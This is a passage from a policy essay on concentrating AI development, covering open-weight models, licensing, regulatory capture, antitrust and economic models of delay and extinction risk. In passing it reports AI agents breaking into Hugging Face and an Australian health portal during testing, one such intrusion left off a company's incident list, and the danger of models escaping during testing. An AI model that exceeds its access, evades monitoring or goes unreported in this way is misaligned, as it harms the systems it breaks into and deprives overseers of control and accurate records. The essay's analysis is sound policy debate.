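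But Konwinski is criticizing an industry that still has several competing companies. Universities already have almost no access to the most advanced systems, so a merger would take less from outside critics than a comparison with open science suggests. It would mainly remove the rival companies' experts, who are among the few people able to check a frontier developer's claims. Konwinski wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, funded by governments and philanthropists. He concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but it could exist alongside one project or several.

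### Access, privacy and open weights

A monopoly would also decide who may use advanced AI, for what purposes, and at what price. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access leaves society fragile. If most software relies on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit it everywhere, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Governments that rely on keeping AI away from dangerous people may also neglect to prepare for somebody leaking a model or finding a cheap way to train one.

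The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) favours spending on resilience, meaning defences that help wherever an attack comes from, over restricting access to AI. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, rewarding people who report software flaws, and using AI to test the defences of schools and hospitals. The essay contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that relied on restricting access would have to keep adding restrictions.

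Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their case is therefore much stronger if AI is expected to remain an ordinary tool than if superintelligence is expected within a few years. Most of the other defences make sense either way, and a single project could also fund them.

The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Users can keep every question on a private machine, and no company or government can remotely alter or withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, which is also why these models are dangerous. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*,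 in the Journal of Democracy, exaggerates when it calls them the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism, since activists have other tools. But a dissident has an obvious reason not to plan a protest with an AI that the police can monitor.

According to Masnick's *open weights* (2026), the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Nvidia organized an open letter opposing limits. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it came out, and Anthropic did not sign.

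The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation, includes a much more ambitious restriction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both governments learn where all the AI chips are, each can disable the other's chips if the agreement breaks down, and nobody may publish more advanced open-weight models. The plan keeps many developers in business, so it doesn't centralize development much, but it does centralize the power to watch how people use AI.

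Critics object that this would remove an important protection against surveillance. Nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments would be physically able to read what passes through, at a time when people would use AI for business, politics and private life. The plan allows services that do not store users' conversations, but it caps their computing power at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the strict version and 100 million for a weaker version, compared with 100 billion for services without this protection. If use reached those limits, only about 0.1% of the computing power would come with any promise of privacy. Each side could punish the other for secretly building superintelligence, but would have little reason to punish it for spying on its own citizens.

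One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how developers trained their models. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with far more private computing power. He thought dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, though better defences might by then prevent the worst outcomes.

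*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) offers another defence, that the point of tracking chips is to make sure neither country can cheat. This answers the objection to governments knowing where the chips are, but not the objection to governments being able to read what the chips process, which the critics consider the larger threat.

Other defenders say that few people run models at home, and that the US government can already obtain conversations from AI companies. The critics respond that the government currently needs a legal reason to demand them, and that private tools protect even people who don't use them. If many people use strong encryption, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and everybody else can switch to it if their government turns against them. But the plan's main critic expects governments to ban powerful open-weight models with or without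 the plan. If so, people would lose those models anyway, and only the extra monitoring should count against the plan.

### The moral case for many centres of influence

Some opponents of a single project think it would wrong people even if it never harmed them. If one organization could overpower everyone else, they would live by its permission and would be unfree even if it treated them well, as a slave is under a kind master. This is the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, persuading people or selling them something is a legitimate way to gain influence, because they can refuse. A coalition of countries would be better than one country, but it would still need the consent of its citizens, which would be hard to get while AI was advancing quickly.

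The same opponents argue that people behave well partly because they depend on others who can object or leave. A project that needed nobody would lose that pressure, even if its leaders were decent when they started. Two or three projects would restore some of it, provided they didn't collude. A single project could also license its models to many companies, but it could still cut them off.

How much this adds to l depends on one's ethics. Someone who values non-domination for its own sake would count a loss for as long as the project held such power, even if it governed perfectly. Someone who cares only about results would count a loss only if that power was likely to do damage, and q and d already include much of that damage.

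Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, relies more on history. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, run by one extremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to many AIs. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, but thinks that plural societies have done the most for people's welfare and freedom and that concentrated power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to centralize.

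A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked Naam to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's two worlds also differ more than the usual policy options do. Merging three companies into one project would be a smaller change than moving from his plural world to his singleton, because three companies are already far from universal access, and a project that sold its models widely would preserve some access.

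A lawful monopoly could still narrow the range of moral and political views without intending to. If everyone asked the same AI how to raise children, how to vote and how to treat animals, its developer's choices would push billions of people in the same direction. Having several companies offers some protection, but perhaps not much. The 241 language models that answered the survey question about existential risk agreed with one another far more than people did. A monopoly that offered models with different outlooks might preserve more variety than three companies whose models have similar outlooks.

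### Competition can erode human influence too

The comparison so far has assumed that people keep their influence if nobody centralizes AI. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would undermine that assumption. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy and pay for labour around 60%, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. AI could end that, and people may speed up the change by no longer learning skills they expect AI to take over.

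The result could look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people get richer through investments or government payments, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes that no person chose. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

If people gradually lost influence even without centralization, the plural future would be worth less than the formula assumes. A policy that slowed this loss could then have a negative l, because people would have more influence under the policy than without it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, so the case for them is weaker if progress stalls.

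Merging the developers might not help much, though, because much of the pressure comes from competition among the companies that use AI. A law firm would have the same reason to replace its junior lawyers whether it bought AI from one supplier or five. To relieve that pressure, a single project would have to limit what its customers could do with AI, and the public would lose some of its access.

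Wide access can also spread dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. That is a strong argument against publishing the weights of some models, but if the resulting deaths amount to a catastrophe, they count toward c, not l.

### Why nobody has measured l

No society has developed the same powerful technology twice, once under a monopoly and once under competition. The Bell studies are about as close as economists have come to that comparison, and they count patents in a few industries over several years. Patent counts are weak evidence of whether people's lives improved, and no evidence of whether people could live by their own values.

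The length of the monopoly matters as much as its effect on research. Opening Bell's patents increased follow-on innovation by 17%, which implies that it was about 15% lower while they were closed. If a monopoly lowered the value of everything by 15% for ten years and then ended without lasting effects, the loss over a thousand years would be only about 0.15%. l is large only if the losses last, for example because the project's early choices permanently determined which values AI systems promote.

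Estimating the loss of pluralism would take several kinds of evidence. Researchers could apply Watzinger and Schnitzer's count of active subcategories to AI research, record how often outsiders find serious flaws that developers missed, and compare the prices and restrictions that users face under different suppliers. They could also test whether people who rely on the same model come to hold more similar opinions. They would then have to forecast which differences would last and decide how much each one matters. That decision is a moral judgement that more data won't settle.

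Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation altogether. They say nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost by restricting AI, and that even the direction of some effects is uncertain. They also find it unclear how to quantify the wrong a government does when it limits people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

Their criticism rules out a precise figure, but a decision may only need a threshold. In the worked example, the policy raises q from 23% to 35%, and d is 0.2. If the policy also cuts c from 50% to 40%, it is worthwhile only if l is below about 6%. If it cuts c to 35%, l can be as high as 14%. Someone who expects a short, reversible monopoly that sells its models widely could reasonably put l below both thresholds, while someone who expects one project to shape the values of every later AI system could put it above both.

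## Licensing and regulatory capture

Licensing is the mildest of the centralizing proposals because it can leave any number of companies in business. The number that remain depends on the cost of a licence, and whether licensing improves safety depends on who shapes the rules.

### How a licence works

Under an ordinary safety law, the authorities punish a company after it breaks a rule. Under a licensing law, the company can't act until they agree. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the best-known case for doing this with frontier AI, and pointed out that governments already do it for air travel, power generation, medicines and banks. A scheme for AI would run roughly as follows:

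1. The law sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, above which a developer needs permission.
2. A developer that expects to cross the threshold applies, and describes its model, its security and its plans for release.
3. The developer or an outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
4. The regulator approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions.
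5. Inspectors visit, and the company reports serious incidents.
6. The regulator can withdraw the licence if the company breaks the conditions or the model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

The licence can cover release, training or both. A licence for release resembles drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for the most dangerous models, because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally first. A licence for training would let the regulator check security before the training run began. This has precedents too. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. A training licence centralizes development more than a release licence, since a company that can't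 get one can't build the model.

### What compliance costs a small firm

If complying costs $50 million a year regardless of a company's size, the cost is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 50% for one earning $100 million.

A threshold can exempt the smaller firm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires disclosure rather than a licence, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a licensing law used the same threshold, the $100 million firm would pay nothing, but a firm that grew just past $500 million would owe the full $50 million, or 10% of its revenue. If that firm normally keeps 20% of revenue as profit, its profit would fall from $100 million to $50 million and wouldn't recover until revenue reached $750 million. Some firms would stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a company that already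 had a licence. Phasing the duties in would avoid this drop in profit. If compliance cost 10% of revenue above $500 million, up to the full $50 million at $1 billion, a firm's profit would never fall as it grew.

Another weakness of exempting companies with low revenue is that a start-up with no sales but rich investors could train a very dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up, but it would also burden an honest newcomer. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organizations.

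The $50 million may not matter much at the frontier, where a new model costs billions to develop. Waiting for approval could cost more. A start-up that spends $40 million a month on staff and chips would spend $120 million during a three-month review, while its established rivals kept selling models the regulator had already approved.

Licensing still has far less harm to offset than a single project. Suppose it raises the entrenchment probability, q, from 23% to 24% and causes a 1% loss from reduced pluralism, with d at 0.2. To break even, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point if that probability started at 50%, and by 1.9 points, more than a third of the risk, if it started at 5%. These inputs are invented, but a useful licence could plausibly achieve the one-point reduction. A licence that regulated firms had reshaped to serve themselves might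 not, since it could do the same harm without making catastrophe less likely.

### How an industry gets the rules it wants

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation and then shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since it was created in 1938.

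Industries tend to win contests over regulation because the gains go to a few firms and the costs fall on many people. If a rule kept out competitors and raised the price of AI subscriptions by $5 a year for 100 million people, three companies would share an extra $500 million a year, which would more than pay for a team of lobbyists. Each subscriber would lose only $5 a year, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the bill.

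Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) expects capture to be worse where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise consult experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that capture can happen this way without bribery. It adds that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from other industries that AI threatens, including universities, health care, finance, law and the media. Those industries might care more about slowing AI than about making it safe, so if they captured the regulator, the main cost would be delay.

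Stigler describes rules that are too strict for newcomers, but capture can also make rules too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a bad rule that officials devised on their own isn't capture, and neither is a good rule that companies lobbied for. The direction of capture matters because the remedies conflict. Licences should be easier to get if incumbents have made them needlessly hard to get, but tests should be harder if incumbents have talked the regulator out of testing them properly.

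### What AI policy experts expected

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

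| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies' money and computing power steer research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
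| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence policy through the press |

Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Most of them feared weak rules or none at all. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more.

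Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. One expert said that AI companies weren't trying to do this yet because they hadn't found a way to make money. Anthropic's record public offering suggests that this reason no longer holds. Another said that regulatory barriers make no difference when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument. But the former staffer also suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their rivals have to pay for it too.

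The study is better evidence of what informed people worried about than of how laws get made. The experts who named agenda-setting did not measure its effect, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. The study is still a useful corrective to the 2023 debate, in which people who warned of capture usually meant Stigler's version.

### The dispute of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* replied that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it covered only systems above some scale.

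In their July white paper, Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models pose three problems that ordinary regulation handles badly. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks and imitation. They thought punishing a company after a disaster would be too late. But they also thought licences could be excessive for the models of the time and warranted only for the riskiest activities, if other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that a regulator without enough expertise would be vulnerable to capture, and suggested involving many interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating staff, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. Critics noticed that several of the contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

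One of those critics was Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make impossible to misuse. He argued that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service. But this would make whoever has the full model much more powerful than everyone else, and a licensing board that decides who may have it could become the most powerful group in the world. People who wanted that power would steal the models, pay to train their own, or work their way into the companies and the board. Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead, for example by requiring disclosure and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

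This relies on Howard's claim that training a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim was easier to believe in 2023, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that employees had warned months earlier that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing. A law that applies only once a customer uses a model would come too late to prevent harm the model causes before release. Howard's point about unequal power has held up better, and it applies more strongly to a single project than to licensing.

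Narayanan and Kapoor objected on more practical grounds in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023). They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and do so more intrusively as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 million seven years later, and far more organizations could afford to train it than anyone could police. They concluded that licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most. It would also increase concentration, so that a job applicant, for example, might be rejected everywhere because all the employers use the same model. They saw the lobbying for licences as capture already under way, since licensed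 companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand AI.

An unenforceable licence is unlikely to be a serious threat to competition, but it could be if honest start-ups stayed out while criminals and foreign developers carried on. That would be the worst outcome for licensing, and it is the main reason to care about enforcement abroad. Whether the few years are worth having depends on what people do with them. In the race models, a year or so of extra safety work lowers the risk considerably, so supporters of licensing could accept this estimate and still want the licence.

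No American law yet requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the lighter measures chosen by California, New York and Illinois, which are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Senate's September draft combined the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, which would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable precautions.

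The closest thing to a federal licence is the White House's unpublished testing framework. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that when the framework was nearly finished in July, it was still unclear how a review would work. Such secrecy favours incumbents, even if nobody intends it to, because a company that talks to the White House every week can find out the rules while a newcomer can't.

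### What happened when drugs needed proof

Economists have measured the effects of licensing most thoroughly in medicine. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected on safety grounds within a set time. Amendments passed that year required companies to get the FDA's approval and to prove that their drugs worked.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments to US drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Companies introduced about 40 genuinely new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He projected that without the law the number would have stayed near 40. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

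Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and that it also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where regulation was looser. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, they made research about half as productive, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline. Grabowski and Vernon also found that drug innovation became more concentrated in the biggest firms, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, although research was also getting more expensive for other reasons.

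The FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective, so many of the older drugs were no great loss. The amendments passed because of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. But Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence. The most famous harm that drug licensing prevented therefore supports having a competent official run a safety check, but it is little evidence for or against the heavier requirements that followed.

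Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying the FDA's system would work badly for frontier AI. A drug stays the same after approval, while developers and customers keep giving a model new tools and further training. A drug trial can also count side effects in a few thousand patients, but no trial can count how often a model would help cause a pandemic. Peltzman's method would miss most of the benefit if licensing prevented one enormous accident, and most of the cost if licensing helped a few companies entrench themselves permanently.

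### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could avoid the need for a licensing agency by agreeing among themselves to be careful, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments as far as possible (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

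Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the leaders' exchange was an illegal agreement to give customers a product that improves more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several laboratories about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

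The companies have a reasonable defence, since separately announcing the same opinion doesn't necessarily amount to an agreement. If a court found an agreement, safety might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court answered that the law doesn't allow an industry to argue that competition itself is harmful.

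Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He added that officials wouldn't need to take part. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

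Hawley worries about capture in Stigler's sense. Executives who are allowed to discuss how fast to release models could easily also discuss which customers to leave to each other, and if no official is in the room, nobody outside would know. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which safety talks they consider lawful. That would carry less of this risk because the companies could still face prosecution, but for the same reason their lawyers might not let them agree on anything important.

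Antitrust law, though written to disperse economic power, could also strengthen the case for concentrating political power over AI. In the race models, a common speed limit lowers the risk more than merging two companies does. If antitrust law stops companies from agreeing on a limit themselves, the limit would have to come from the government, through a law, a licence or a single project.

### Audits that go to the board

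By contrast, the commitment that companies signed at the White House on September 29 left nearly everything to them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, and hire outside auditors, with an independent board-level committee reviewing the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

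Görgen says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that the committee meant each company's own board, and objects that no public authority receives the audit reports. An auditor in this position works for the company it audits and reports anything alarming to the directors, who have a duty to shareholders and may have approved the release schedule themselves. An outside auditor is still likely to find things that insiders missed, and a good board would act on the warning, but under this arrangement the public has no way to tell which boards are good.

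It isn't clear that this is capture. The outcome resembles the weak regulation that most of Wei's experts feared, and the companies' leaders were present. But Trump opposed AI legislation for his own reasons, and at least one of the companies wanted more regulation. The day before, Amodei had brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. If the president would have refused to regulate anyway, industry influence didn't cause the outcome, and the case fails half of the definition of capture.

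The commitment barely centralizes development, since it keeps no one out of the market. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a body that could change that, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen reports that it would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. He also says that OpenAI had just left an intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal off its own published list. If Congress later made the authority's standards compulsory, as governments often do with industry standards, every newcomer would have to meet requirements written by three incumbents.

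## The cost of delay and what economic models say about it

Each year that a beneficial technology is delayed, people go without its benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. Advanced AI might eventually prevent many of them, so supporters of a policy that delays AI by two years have to justify the deaths that earlier AI might have prevented. But a centralizing policy could also bring AI sooner, in which case both its benefits and its dangers would arrive earlier.

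### Whether centralization slows AI down

If nothing else changes, a merger of AI companies would probably speed up research, because the merged project would have all their chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed. Under that assumption, a merger of three equal companies would do research about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. The period in which AI takes over AI research would then last about 12.5 months instead of 18.

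The project could also keep to the original 18 months. It would then need only a sixth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and could shift the difference, a third of the total, to safety research. The same merger could therefore lead to faster AI or to much more safety research with no delay, depending on what its managers want.

However, slow procurement, long waits for security clearances and the lack of a rival might slow a government project down. These problems would have to cut the merged project's research productivity by more than 42% to make it slower than the separate companies. That is a large drop, although the calculation ignores what the companies now learn from one another.

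Fast development doesn't guarantee early benefits. A classified project could build powerful AI ahead of schedule but keep it from hospitals and businesses for years.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Society runs an AI for T years. Consumption per person, c, grows from c₀ at a rate g, and there is a yearly risk δ that everyone dies. A planner chooses T to maximize

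e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first term is the chance of survival, and u is utility, a measure of how good life is at a given level of consumption. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

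If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the AI should run until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of the utility function, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the AI should run for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. With more curvature (γ = 2), utility is 6 today and would reach only 7 with infinite wealth, so the AI should run for 4.5 years, making people 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, and the AI should never start under either assumption about utility.

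Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year and a death rate of 1% a year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, nearly logarithmic | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
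| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives change the answer so much because a second century of life can be as good as the first, whereas more wealth adds little for people who are already rich. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of the average life by a third, which would justify a 25% risk even if nobody got any richer.

The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. With γ at 2, that risk is well below the 29% cutoff that applies if AI would greatly extend life, but just above the 4.9% cutoff that applies if it would not. Economists have no special knowledge of whether AI would greatly extend life.

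Jones's model includes consumption, lifespans and extinction, but not the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, which is the main benefit a centralizing policy is supposed to offer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of a pause. According to a correction from August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys and behaviour, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

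Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a ten-year programme of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. Suppose it lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points:

- Each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
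- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

On these cautious assumptions, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it is worth about $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of what the programme would achieve, which makes the benefits over 20 times the cost. They calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the case doesn't rely on caring about distant generations.

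Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic is sound, but the 0.1 points is a judgement that they defend only as a low bar. Most of their programme is unrelated to AI, which gets at most $10 billion. They count public spending as the cost, so anyone using the method for a policy that slows AI has to add the cost of the delay. They do recognize that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and consumer goods.

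Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, arrives at even larger sums. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them it is zero.

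These percentages look far too high for the inputs. Cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 a person, while spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The equations in the March 2025 draft seem to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. Under conventional accounting, even the first dollar spent would cost more than the safety it buys if the risk is 1%. If the risk is 5%, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety, so many people who take AI risk seriously should still favour spending a good deal. The main example places no value on future generations, and counting them would justify more spending.

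### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

The models discussed so far treat AI as something society either has or doesn't have. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who can introduce it one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but a disaster may reveal that it is harmful, and some sectors already using it will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities.

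Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose the probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it has a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten quiet years the probability is about 8%. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adds others as confidence grows, usually slowly at first.

A technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, spread more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If those are impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

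This argument supports controlling how people use AI, and it applies equally whether there are ten developers or one. It doesn't cover dangers that arise before anyone adopts an AI system, such as theft or an escape during testing. The economic model also assumes that the technology improves at the same pace whatever the planner decides, so slow adoption never slows development. It further assumes that the planner learns just as much whether or not anyone uses the technology, which favours waiting. If people discover most dangers through use, they would learn less by waiting.

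### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. His calculation counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

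Delaying superintelligence can make its launch safer, but people die in the meantime. The table shows the delay that maximizes life expectancy, with figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at first | 20% risk at first | 50% risk at first | 80% risk at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
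| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it makes almost no progress, waiting achieves little.

These waits are probably too short, because the model converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. The 170,000 daily deaths are only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, since most people alive today will die decades from now. Using that rate in the same formula lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the aging of today's population. A large improvement in the quality of life would shorten the wait again.

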